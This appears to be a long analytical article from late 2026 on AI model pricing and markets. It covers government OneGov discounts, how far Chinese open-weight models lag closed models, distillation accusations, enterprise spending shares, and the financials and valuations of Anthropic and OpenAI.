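OpenAI renewed first, with a 27-month agreement that GSA announced on 10 September. From 1 October, it gives agencies 50% off token charges with no minimum spend, and state, local and tribal governments can use it too. OpenAI also waived a licence fee of $15 per user per month, according to *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* (Will, 2026). OpenAI said that more than 1 million government employees already had access to ChatGPT and that the new deal would extend access to about 23 million people.

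Anthropic took longer to agree to terms similar to OpenAI's, first extending its $1 offer to the end of October (Will, 2026, *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*). Wilkinson writes that agencies now get 40% off Claude tokens, also with no minimum. The discount lasts until January 2029.

Google is still charging 47 cents. Its offer expired on 15 November, and two days later GSA's website showed a second extension, to 28 February 2027. Google declined to comment, according to *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (Will, 2026), and it has not announced a price for after February 2027. Grok's original offer runs until March 2027, so xAI hasn't yet had to set a renewal price.

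All four were in GSA's price table in late November, though Claude had been missing for a time before that. An undated version of the list, old enough to show ChatGPT's offer ending in August, leaves out Claude without giving a reason, while the May list includes it. Claude was probably missing in the weeks between Trump's order against Anthropic in February and the court ruling that suspended the order in March.

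### What agencies pay now

Many agencies may still pay less than they would have before OneGov, even though going from $1 a year to paying for every token is an enormous percentage increase. With half off, an agency spends less than the old $191 per user if its average user needs less than $382 of tokens a year at list prices, or about $32 a month. The median business on Ramp spent about half that per employee on AI in October. An agency with many programmers running coding agents could easily spend far more.

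The bill is also harder to predict. Wilkinson cites warnings about this from the research firms Gartner and Forrester, and GSA advises agencies to set usage limits. Agencies encouraged staff to use AI while it was nearly free, and some of that use will probably stop now that someone has to pay for it.

The labs still don't have much pricing power over the government. OpenAI's and Anthropic's government discounts are larger than the one OpenAI gave Replit, even though agencies don't have to commit to spending anything. If a year of near-free use had made agencies dependent on one lab, that lab could have charged them something closer to the list price.

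The new agreements also make multi-homing cheaper than ordinary seat licences would, because an agency can keep accounts with both OpenAI and Anthropic and pay nothing for an account it isn't using. They last more than two years but fix only the discount, not how much an agency buys.

Google may be able to keep its price near zero for longer because it sells these agencies other products. Its OneGov offer includes 20% off its cloud services, and it sells agencies its Workspace office suite at a large discount. If Gemini leads an agency to buy more cloud computing, Google can make money on the customer without charging for the assistant. OpenAI and Anthropic have no comparable business that could fund a long giveaway.

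### How much the market could be worth

GSA says its AI agreements have saved about $1.4 billion and expanded access for roughly 3.5 million federal employees. That is about $400 per employee, more than twice the old price of a ChatGPT licence. The savings estimate probably includes several products for each person, and agencies would never have bought all of them at normal prices, so it is a poor guide to how much revenue the labs gave up or could earn later.

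By a rough calculation, OpenAI would receive $60 million a year after the discount if the 1 million government employees who already had ChatGPT each used $10 worth of tokens a month at list prices. If all 23 million people covered by the new deal used that much, it would receive about $1.4 billion. The larger figure would be only about 2% of Anthropic's run-rate revenue in July. Government work would contribute much more if agencies began using coding agents heavily, as businesses have.

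Agencies' choices over the winter should show how well the labs can keep them as customers. Until the end of February, an agency can pay OpenAI for every token or use Gemini for 47 cents. If many keep paying OpenAI, either their staff strongly prefer ChatGPT or switching is harder than it seemed when prices were near zero.

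## Low-priced open-weight models from China

Google's 47-cent offer to US agencies ends in February, but anyone can download an open-weight model and run it indefinitely, usually without paying the company that trained it. The strongest come from Chinese labs such as DeepSeek, Moonshot (which makes Kimi) and Z.ai (which makes GLM). They trail the best American models by only a few months, and most cost far less to use. Yet Menlo Ventures estimates that open-weight models account for 19% of business usage and only 4% of spending.

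### How far behind they are

The best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind closed models on 3 December 2026, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Raschka counts the days since a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high on an Artificial Analysis index. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, and Claude Fable 5.1 was the first closed model to reach that level. The leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

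This figure grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November. But Moonshot had been selling access to the model since 23 October, so by this measure customers could buy a Chinese model equal to Fable 5.1 about 52 days after Fable's release. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, trailed by 177 days.

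In cybersecurity the gap is about twice as long. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measures it with an index of cybersecurity skills from the research group Epoch AI. The top open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the score that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, found a similar gap of four to seven months for two slightly older Chinese models.

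Raschka and Epoch both look back to when closed models reached the same score, so their estimates differ mostly because of what they tested and when. Epoch published its estimate on 16 October, a week before K3.1 Pro came out. The new model may not have narrowed the cybersecurity gap much anyway. Moonshot deliberately reduced its ability to write working exploits (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

Public benchmarks may also make the followers look better than they are, because developers can train for them. *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost half. Some of that difference could come from hosting companies that run the open models badly.

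The gap between open models and the best closed models is no longer shrinking steadily. *How far behind is open-source AI?* put it at close to ten months when DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. Epoch put it at three months in October 2025 and at an average of four months for early 2026 (Edwards and Emberson, 2026, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*).

### How followers catch up

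A lab that is behind knows which approaches work before it spends money on them. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Interconnects AI's *Kimi K3* attributed the model to good work in known areas, such as data, algorithms and training environments, done with far fewer resources than Anthropic or OpenAI has. Chinese labs also publish many of their methods, which saves other labs from repeating the experiments.

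New designs make models cheaper to train and run. Moonshot found that changing how information passes between a model's layers could save 20% of the computing needed for training. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses about 50 billion of them for each token, and the smaller number largely determines the running cost. The software company Druva points out that GLM-5.2 uses a tenth as many parameters per token as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and scores 51 on Artificial Analysis's index, compared with Llama's 9.

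Followers can also distil a leader's model. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes how researchers in Shanghai chose about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train one of Alibaba's models. The developer pays for each answer once and can reuse it in training. At the $40 per million tokens that Anthropic charges for Fable 5.2's output, ten billion tokens of answers would cost $400,000. But distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model does, and the follower still needs a lot of computing power.

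### The US accusation

In a joint advisory in September 2026, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models on an industrial scale, and described distillation as the core of these companies' strategy. They said the companies had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, partly through proxy services that hid where the requests came from. They also said that Moonshot had used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and that DeepSeek's well-known $5.6 million training cost was misleading because it left out the cost of distilled data.

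Some of the dates in the accusation can't be right. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September. These errors are a reason for caution about the details, but they don't disprove the main charge.

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and said distillation was common practice, including among American companies. It accused the United States of double standards and threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acted against Chinese AI companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). In private talks in July, Chinese officials had said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no firm commitments.

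People disagree about how much distillation has narrowed the gap. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Interconnects AI argues that people who focus on distillation overlook how labs now train their models by trial and error on simulated tasks, which Chinese labs can build themselves.

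Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro after American labs had strengthened their defences against distillation. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) presents it as a counterexample to the claim that Chinese models depend entirely on copying. But K3.1 Pro builds on K3, so it may still benefit from data that Moonshot collected before the defences improved. A new Chinese model trained from scratch would be a better test of whether Chinese labs can keep up without distillation. If it also comes within two or three months of the leaders, blocking distillation will do little to lengthen their leads.

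### Usage and spending

岳 and 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026) report more of Menlo's figures for American businesses:

| | Open-weight models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens, September 2025 | 11% | 89% |
| Share of tokens, September 2026 | 19% | 81% |
| Share of spending, September 2025 | 6% | 94% |
| Share of spending, September 2026 | 4% | 96% |
| Growth in tokens over the year | 22.5-fold | 12.1-fold |
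| Average price per million tokens, 2026 | $0.13 | $0.70 |

Chinese models received 89% of spending on open-weight models. Kimi received 61% and DeepSeek 15%, while Llama, the most popular American one, received 7%.

A token run through an open-weight model brings in about 18% as much money as one run through a closed model, since (4 ÷ 19) ÷ (96 ÷ 81) ≈ 0.18. The average prices give almost the same figure, 19%, but Menlo may have used them to calculate the spending shares, so the two results may not be independent. The same calculation for September 2025 gives 52%. Open-weight models therefore lost spending share while gaining usage because their average price fell from about half that of closed models to less than a fifth.

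The calculation has several weaknesses:

- Rounding alone allows any result from about 15% to 21%.
- 财联社's *Anthropic投资人：美国企业的开源支出账单近9成流向中国公司* (2026) describes the 19% as a share of tokens on a platform. If the spending share comes from Menlo's survey of about 400 business decision-makers, the two figures cover different customers.
- Many buyers don't know what they use. In VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026), 27% of companies that answered couldn't say with confidence which of their models were open-weight.
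- A company that runs a downloaded model on its own chips pays for hardware and electricity, which Menlo may not count as spending on models.

The averages also don't compare equally good models. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and half as much as Claude Opus 5.5. In July, Willison noted that the older Kimi K3 cost 94 cents per task in Artificial Analysis's tests, compared with $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The best Chinese models are no longer especially cheap, so the $0.13 average must come mostly from weaker models and from repeated text, which costs less.

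Publishing the weights also limits what a Chinese lab can charge. Any company with enough chips can sell access to Kimi, so competition between hosts pushes the price towards the cost of running it. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* explains that Moonshot still has a reason to publish, because its model can spread much further on other companies' computers than on Moonshot's alone.

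The 4% share understates how much revenue the American labs could lose to open-weight models. Businesses run 2,900 trillion tokens through open-weight models each month, which comes to about $4.5 billion a year at $0.13 per million tokens. The same tokens would come to about $24 billion a year at the closed models' average price. Much of that work wouldn't happen at the higher price, so the labs' actual loss is smaller, but it could still be several times what the open-weight suppliers earn.

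### Why buyers pay more for the best model

A model's mistakes can cost far more than its tokens. Suppose a task costs $1 with the best model, which fails 5% of the time, and 20 cents with a cheap one, which fails 10% of the time. If each failure takes $50 of an employee's time to fix, the average task costs $3.50 with the best model and $5.20 with the cheap one. The cheap model saves money only if a failure costs less than $16 to fix.

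Small differences in reliability also add up over long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish 50 steps without a mistake in 61% of attempts, compared with 36% for an agent that gets each step right 98% of the time. Real agents can catch some of their own mistakes, so the difference is usually smaller, but it helps explain why businesses spend so much on the best models for coding.

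Speed and support also matter. *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code* describes a test that kept Anthropic's harness and changed only the model, using OpenRouter. Switching was easy, but K3 felt very slow at first. A business that gets a Chinese model from a hosting company also has to rely on that host for support, since the lab that trained the model may have no contract with either of them.

Weak safeguards in low-priced models are another reason to pay more for an alternative. In tests by the non-profit SaferAI, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or potentially dangerous biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A company that puts such a model in a public product has to add its own protections. Weak safeguards matter less for internal work, and a company that runs the model on its own servers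 has more control over confidential data.

Buyers may also worry that the US government will restrict Chinese models. US officials have warned China that some distillation could amount to theft of intellectual property, and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic showed how quickly the government can make contractors stop using a supplier. Buyers can keep their data out of China by using an American host, but a ban on the model would still affect them.

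### Cheap models are spreading anyway

American companies already host Chinese models and build on them. When Cursor based its own coding model on a Chinese one, it used the American hosting company Fireworks to run the model during training, according to 观察者网. Hsiao (2026) reported in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers were launching products built on Chinese models by July 2026.

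Usage data show the same trend. *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026) reports that open-weight models' share of business tokens on the platform of the data company Databricks rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in November. A few very large customers could explain much of that rapid rise. The increase on OpenRouter has lasted longer. By 1 November, Chinese models had processed more tokens there than American ones for 27 weeks in a row (吕, 2026, *美国企业支付开源模型费用89%流向中国*).

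Buyers are also paying more attention to price. In VentureBeat's September survey, 23% of companies named the cost per million tokens as a factor in choosing AI infrastructure, up from 11% in August, although different people may have answered each month.

A company can use a router to send easy tasks to a cheap open-weight model and difficult ones to a closed model. If it moves 60% of its tokens to the open-weight model at Menlo's average prices, its bill falls by almost half. Some companies also train an open-weight model on their own examples. Menlo found that 10% of AI developers did this in 2026, up from 6% the year before, and that 91% of them needed outside help.

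### The falling price of a fixed capability

The price of a given level of capability can fall quickly once a follower reaches it. Anthropic's 20% price cut for Fable 5.2 implies that Fable 5.1 had cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. About 52 days after Fable 5.1's release, K3.1 Pro matched its score and cost 80% less. The price fell even more steeply in January 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. By Raschka's count, R1 was 130 days behind o1.

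Prices per token can exaggerate the saving, because one model may need more tokens than another for the same job. Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on most benchmarks in Moonshot's own tests and, according to Artificial Analysis, cost about half as much per task. These comparisons also come from moments when a cheap model had just appeared. Prices have fallen more slowly over a longer period. Du estimates a 600-fold drop between 2020 and 2026, which is a little under threefold a year.

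Anthropic, like the Chinese labs, is pushing these prices down. It released Opus 5.5 in September, within weeks of Fable 5.1. Opus 5.5 scored 58 on Artificial Analysis's main index, against 53 for Fable 5.1, and cost 60% less, at $4 and $20 per million tokens. Anthropic had therefore made most of the price cut before K3.1 Pro came out.

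## The prices of Anthropic and OpenAI and the growth they require

Cheaper new models and contract discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Nolan's (2026) report on the company's amended prospectus, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Revenue still rose 47%, but would have risen 52% without the cuts. Lower prices will probably reduce revenue more in the fourth quarter, because Anthropic released the cheaper Opus 5.5 only in September and the cheaper Fable 5.2 in November.

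Investors expect much more growth. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November at a value of about $1.5 trillion, or 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. OpenAI is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Neither company's current profit comes close to justifying its price, so investors are betting on each company's sales and profit margins several years from now.

### Anthropic's accounts

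Anthropic's October prospectus gave results for the first half of the year, and an amendment on 2 November added the third quarter. The exact figures are in Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Subtracting the second quarter from the first half gives the first quarter:

| 2026 | Revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Operating profit or loss |
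|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7 billion | – | –$1.7 billion |
| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | 144% | +$1.0 billion |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | 47% | –$0.6 billion |

The third-quarter loss looks worse than it was because it includes $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' charitable donations. Nolan reports that, excluding those charges and employees' pay in shares, Anthropic had an operating margin of 15%, down from 19% in the second quarter. Its net losses were far larger, at $80.7 billion in the first half and $23.3 billion in the third quarter, but they came mostly from notes that investors can convert into shares. The notes became more valuable as Anthropic did, and Anthropic records that increase as a loss. Mowshowitz, who takes a favourable view of the company's finances, points out that it had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion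 in the first half.

The slowdown in growth is more worrying, and it may have been sharper than the quarterly figures show. Anthropic's run-rate revenue was $65 billion at the end of July. If that was July's revenue multiplied by 12, revenue was $5.4 billion in July and averaged $5.8 billion a month in August and September, only about 7% more. Most of the 47% increase would then have come from growth between April and July. This check is rough because run-rate revenue and the revenue in a company's accounts don't always cover the same sales.

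Mowshowitz mostly blames the slowdown on a period of weaker Anthropic models. Users disliked several versions of Opus, Fable had problems over data retention, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the summer. If he is right about the models, a few months of weaker releases were enough to slow Anthropic's growth considerably, so customers can't have been very locked in. But growth of 144% a quarter could not have lasted anyway, and total customer spending still rose.

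### What 900% retention measures

Net revenue retention is what last year's customers pay now, as a percentage of what they paid then. Anthropic's was about 900% at the end of September, so its customers from a year earlier were paying about nine times as much. Before the filing, PitchBook had estimated 140%, with an upper limit of 170%.

The measure combines spending growth and customer departures in one number, so fast growth can hide many departures. Suppose a lab has 100 customers that each pay $1 million a year. Over the next year 60 leave, and the other 40 increase their spending to $22.5 million each. Revenue from the original group rises from $100 million to $900 million, so retention is 900% even though most of the customers left.

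A customer can also stay while giving most of its new work to competitors. A company that spent $1 million on AI last year, all of it with Anthropic, might spend $20 million this year, $9 million of it with Anthropic. Anthropic's retention for this customer is again 900%, but its share of the customer's AI budget has fallen from 100% to 45%. Something like this is probably common, since at least half of the businesses buying AI through Ramp in October paid both Anthropic and OpenAI.

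If the same company then keeps its budget at $20 million and cuts Anthropic's share from 45% to 36%, retention falls to 80%. The customer moved a much smaller part of its budget away from Anthropic than it had the year before, but this time its budget didn't grow to offset the loss. Gross revenue retention is a better test of loyalty. It counts lost and reduced spending but ignores increases.

The 900% retention figure is still good news for Anthropic. Its total third-quarter revenue was about 12 times that of a year earlier. If the retention figure compares the same two quarters, last year's customers provided roughly $12.4 billion of the $17.0 billion, and newer customers provided the rest. Businesses that tried Claude evidently found a lot more work for it. But almost everyone was buying more AI that year, so the figure can't show what these customers will do when budgets stop growing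 and a rival offers an equally good model for less.

### Cancellable revenue and fixed compute costs

Anthropic's purchase commitments far exceed what its customers have committed to pay. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80% of the company's first-half revenue, or $13.1 billion, came from businesses that pay by use. Much of the company's revenue comes from contracts that let customers reduce their use or leave with little or no notice.

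Remaining performance obligations are revenue that customers have contracted to pay but that a company has not yet recorded. Anthropic had $10.8 billion of these at the end of June, and the November amendment lists $13.8 billion. The later figure equals less than 11 weeks of revenue at the third-quarter pace. The obligations grew 28% while revenue grew 47%, even though Anthropic has been offering discounts to customers that sign multi-year deals with a fixed minimum.

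About a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of the year came from its five largest customers, but the rest was much more spread out. Rijo reports that about 250 customers had each brought in more than $10 million over the previous 12 months, and more than 11,900 had each brought in at least $100,000.

Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases total about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. That is 65 times what its customers have contracted to pay. About $121 billion is for cloud computing from Google, one of its main competitors. Anthropic owes much of the money regardless of how much its customers use Claude.

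The commitments run over roughly two decades. In equal instalments, they would cost Anthropic about $45 billion a year, or two thirds of its revenue at the third-quarter pace. If its revenue reached $423 billion, the amount that the $1.5 trillion price requires in the calculation below, the same payments would take about a tenth of it. The real payments won't be equal, and Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to need still more computing power. But the comparison shows why the company can't stop growing and rely on revenue from its current customers.

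Fixed costs also make profits very sensitive to sales. Suppose a lab earns $100, pays $60 for computing power it has committed to and $25 for everything else, and keeps $15. If its customers use 20% less, its revenue falls to $80 while its costs barely change, so it loses about $5. If a rival forces it to cut prices by 20%, it loses the same amount even if it keeps all its customers.

Waiting for customers to commit first would be expensive too. In the third quarter Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on computing power under short-term contracts, which it says costs "significantly more" than under its multi-year deals. If the short-term price was 50% higher than the multi-year price, Anthropic could have saved about $1.7 billion, or 10% of its revenue, by committing earlier. A lab that runs short of capacity also has to turn customers away, and they can go to a rival. A lab that buys too much may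 be able to rent some out, but probably at a low price if AI demand is weaker than expected everywhere.

### The listing

On 17 November, two days before its shares began trading, Anthropic planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). It then sold 980 million at $83 each. This valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, well below the $2 trillion that investors had expected, Pejic writes. The valuation was more than 50% above the $965 billion of Anthropic's previous funding round. Including a private sale of shares, Anthropic raised about $119.5 billion before expenses, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s ANT Joins Direxion’s Trillions ETF* (2026).

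The price has moved a lot since then. The first-day figures below, which imply that Anthropic has about 18 billion shares, come from ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The late-November prices are from AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026), and the 4 December prices are from 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026).

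| 2026 | Share price | Value of the company |
|---|---|---|
| Offer price | $83.00 | $1.50 trillion |
| 19 November, opening price | $111.50 | $2.01 trillion |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | $1.75 trillion |
| Low in the following week | $73.85 | $1.33 trillion |
| 30 November, close | $106.45 | $1.92 trillion |
| 4 December, high | $124.17 | $2.24 trillion |
| 4 December, 9:47 am | $114.44 | $2.06 trillion |

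Anthropic's shares rose by two thirds in less than two weeks, with no new quarterly results. Pejic attributes the rise to the company's inclusion in an MSCI share index and news that its models might have broken some quantum-encryption standards. Anthropic will also join the Nasdaq-100 index on 21 December, according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026), and funds that track the index will then have to buy its shares.

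The public offering covered only about 5% of Anthropic's shares, so modest buying or selling can move the price a lot. A rise of $700 billion in a few days is therefore weak evidence that investors have learned anything about the loyalty of Anthropic's customers. More shares will come onto the market when the agreements that stop insiders from selling expire. Moadel (2026), in *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week*, names those expiries and insider sales as the main threats to the recent price.

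### OpenAI's losses and its valuation target

OpenAI's shares don't trade publicly, so most of what outsiders know about its finances comes from figures that it gave to investors and that reporters then obtained. Its revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter, nearly 50% more than in the second and almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). OpenAI is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and has put off any listing until 2027.

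OpenAI's losses are also growing. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), which draws on a Wall Street Journal report, puts the company's adjusted operating loss at $10.9 billion in the third quarter, up from $10.1 billion in the second. OpenAI lost $1.09 for each dollar of revenue, down from $1.50. These figures exclude employees' pay in shares, which came to another $2.6 billion in the third quarter.

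Before pay in shares and Anthropic's donation charges, Anthropic made about $2.5 billion in the quarter while OpenAI lost $10.9 billion. That gap of more than $13 billion is very large for companies with revenue of $17 billion and $10 billion, even if their accounting differs. Part of it is presumably the cost of serving people who use ChatGPT for free. With share pay and donations included, Pejic calculates that OpenAI's operating loss was 24 times Anthropic's, but that ratio is misleading because Anthropic nearly broke even.

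OpenAI is becoming more like Anthropic, though, in its reliance on business customers. Its president, Greg Brockman, said that its enterprise business doubled in the third quarter and now brings in more than half of its revenue. Enterprise revenue must therefore have grown by at least $2.5 billion, roughly three quarters of OpenAI's total increase of about $3.3 billion. OpenAI is competing with Anthropic for these customers, often with large discounts like Replit's.

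In October, OpenAI put its run-rate revenue at about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026). The lower figure fits the accounts much better. Four times the third quarter's revenue is $40 billion, and a run rate based on a fast-growing company's latest month is normally higher than one based on its quarterly average.

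### How fast revenue has to grow

How much a company has to sell to justify its price depends on the return investors want, the profit it makes on each sale and what other investors will pay for that profit later. Suppose someone buys Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, wants a return of 12% a year for five years and receives no dividends:

1. The company has to be worth $1.5 trillion × 1.12⁵, or $2.64 trillion, at the end.
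2. If investors then pay 25 times yearly earnings, it needs a profit of $106 billion a year.
3. If it keeps 25% of its revenue as profit, it needs revenue of $423 billion.
4. Its third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, is about $68 billion. Reaching $423 billion in five years takes growth of 44% a year.

If Anthropic keeps only 15% of its revenue, it needs $705 billion in revenue and growth of 60% a year. The table repeats the calculation for Anthropic's price on the morning of 4 December and for OpenAI's target, with $40 billion as OpenAI's starting revenue.

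| | Value now | Profit needed | Revenue and yearly growth at a 25% margin | Revenue and yearly growth at a 15% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, offer price | $1.5 trillion | $106 billion | $423 billion, 44% | $705 billion, 60% |
| Anthropic, 4 December | $2.06 trillion | $145 billion | $581 billion, 54% | $968 billion, 70% |
| OpenAI, target | $1.25 trillion | $88 billion | $352 billion, 55% | $587 billion, 71% |

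When Anthropic listed, Apple was worth $5.1 trillion and Nvidia $3.6 trillion, so other companies have already exceeded a final value of $2.64 trillion. The difficulty is growing fast enough for five years to reach that value.

Growth of 44% a year is about 10% a quarter, and Anthropic grew 47% in the latest quarter. If it doubles its revenue in the first year, it needs to grow 33% a year after that. But recent growth may be much slower than the quarterly figure. The estimate from July's run-rate revenue implies growth of about 4% a month in August and September, compared with the 3% a month that the offer price requires. Businesses on Ramp increased their spending on Anthropic's tokens by only 0.5% in October.

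OpenAI has a harder task than Anthropic did at the offer price, because it needs faster growth and has to turn a large loss into a profit. Its costs, including pay in shares, were running at $94 billion a year in the third quarter. To earn a profit of $88 billion on revenue of $352 billion, it can let costs rise to no more than $264 billion. Revenue has to grow almost ninefold while costs less than triple. For Anthropic at the offer price, revenue has to grow a little over sixfold, and costs can rise 4.5-fold. Starting from OpenAI's $50 billion run-rate instead of $40 billion lowers the annual growth it needs from 55% to 48%.

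Falling prices make all of these targets harder to reach. If the average price of a token halves every year, Anthropic has to sell nearly three times as many tokens each year to increase revenue by 44%. After five years it would be selling about 200 times as many as now. Such growth is possible, since American businesses ran 12 times as many tokens through closed models in September 2026 as a year before, but Anthropic would also need enough computing power to produce that many tokens.

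### Market size and market share

Revenue of $423 billion is 40% of a $1.06 trillion market, or 20% of a $2.1 trillion market. Menlo Ventures put the market at $177 billion for American businesses in September 2026. From there, it would have to grow 43% a year to reach $1.06 trillion by 2031, or 64% a year to reach $2.1 trillion.

Menlo's figure leaves out consumers and other countries, while Anthropic's revenue includes both. If the comparable market is already twice Menlo's figure, the required growth falls to 24% or 43% a year. Whatever the market's starting size, a lab that loses half its share over five years needs the market to end up twice as large as it would if the lab had kept its share, which multiplies the required growth factor by 1.15 each year. OpenAI lost share faster than that when its portion of spending on model access halved in about two years.

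Anthropic and OpenAI together need $775 billion in revenue to justify both valuations, assuming a 25% margin and Anthropic's offer price. That is 73% of the $1.06 trillion market, which leaves 27% for Google, Microsoft, SpaceX, the Chinese labs and everyone who builds products on the models. In the $2.1 trillion market, the two would need only 37%. An investor who thinks both prices are fair must expect either a very large market or rivals that take only a small share of it, unless the two companies can keep much more than 25% of their revenue as profit.

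### What the calculation leaves out

Several omissions could change the required growth by a lot:

- New shares divide the company among more owners. If Anthropic increases its number of shares by 3% a year to pay employees or raise money, it needs revenue of $490 billion at a 25% margin, or growth of 49% a year instead of 44%.
- Cash reduces what the business itself has to be worth. Mowshowitz counted $131 billion before the listing, and Anthropic then raised about $119.5 billion. Together that is a sixth of the value at the offer price, but Anthropic will probably spend much of it on computing power.
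- The model's margin is what remains after tax and employees' pay in shares. At the American federal tax rate of 21%, keeping 25% means making 32% before tax. Anthropic's adjusted margin of 15% is before both, so even the calculation's 15% case needs a more profitable company than today's.
- Investors may not pay 25 times earnings. At 35 times, Anthropic needs growth of only 35% a year. At 15 times, it needs 60%. They will pay the higher price only if they still expect fast growth in 2031.
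- The calculation assumes that the company survives. If investors see a one-in-five chance of losing everything, from a technical failure, say, or a dispute with the government worse than Anthropic's with the Pentagon, the successful outcome has to be worth a quarter more. The required growth is then 51% a year.

New shares matter more for OpenAI because its revenue doesn't cover its expenses. At its third-quarter pace, it has an operating loss of about $44 billion a year before share-based pay, though an operating loss isn't the same as cash spent. If it covered that amount by selling shares at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, its share count would grow about 3.5% a year, and share-based pay would add nearly another 1%. With 4% more shares a year, the growth it needs rises from 55% to 61%. If its valuation falls, it has to sell more shares to raise the same amount.

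Pejic thinks this is likely, and says OpenAI is caught in a "down-round trap". He argues that a listing would value it far below $1.25 trillion, leaving it short of money and damaging its reputation. His argument was stronger at Anthropic's offer price than when he published it on 4 December. At the same multiple of revenue as Anthropic, OpenAI would have been worth about $880 billion at the offer price, but $1.2 trillion at that morning's price. Anthropic's recovery has made OpenAI's target look fairly ordinary as a multiple of revenue. But OpenAI's losses are still a good reason to value each dollar of its revenue less than Anthropic's.

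### Where optimists and sceptics disagree

PitchBook made one of the most optimistic assessments before the filing. It scored the durability of Anthropic's protection from rivals at 9.0, citing Claude Opus 4.8's lead of 10.6 percentage points over GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a coding test. That lead was a poor basis for judging durability, because OpenAI has released two generations of models since GPT-5.5.

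PitchBook's estimate of retention matters more. If existing customers increase their spending by 40% a year for five years, Anthropic's revenue reaches $365 billion without any new customers. The offer price requires $423 billion, and new customers could easily supply the difference. PitchBook said it would lower its assessment if retention, excluding Google and Amazon, fell below 120%. At 120%, existing customers' spending grows by 20% a year and reaches only $169 billion after five years, so new customers have to provide more than $250 billion.

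The analyst Rolfes was more cautious in Morningstar's interview *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, published before the listing. Rolfes calculated that a price of $2 trillion was about 31 times July's annualised revenue and more than ten times the $190 billion to $200 billion projected for 2028. To justify that price, Anthropic would have to turn the current surge in use into lasting revenue, keep its customers and raise its margins from an estimated 44% to 70%. The shares now trade at about that price. The 2028 projection is quite optimistic, and even if Anthropic meets it, revenue would then have to grow by more than 40% a year until 2031 to reach the $581 billion in the table.

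Both accept that demand is growing quickly and differ mainly over why customers will stay. PitchBook contrasts Anthropic with AI companies that sell mostly to consumers, who stay out of habit rather than under contract. In an earlier interview, Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, Rolfes said that Anthropic's revenue "looks repeatable but not necessarily contractual". The prospectus supports this, since customer contracts cover less than 11 weeks of revenue. But customers may keep buying without a contract, and so far they have bought far more than PitchBook expected.

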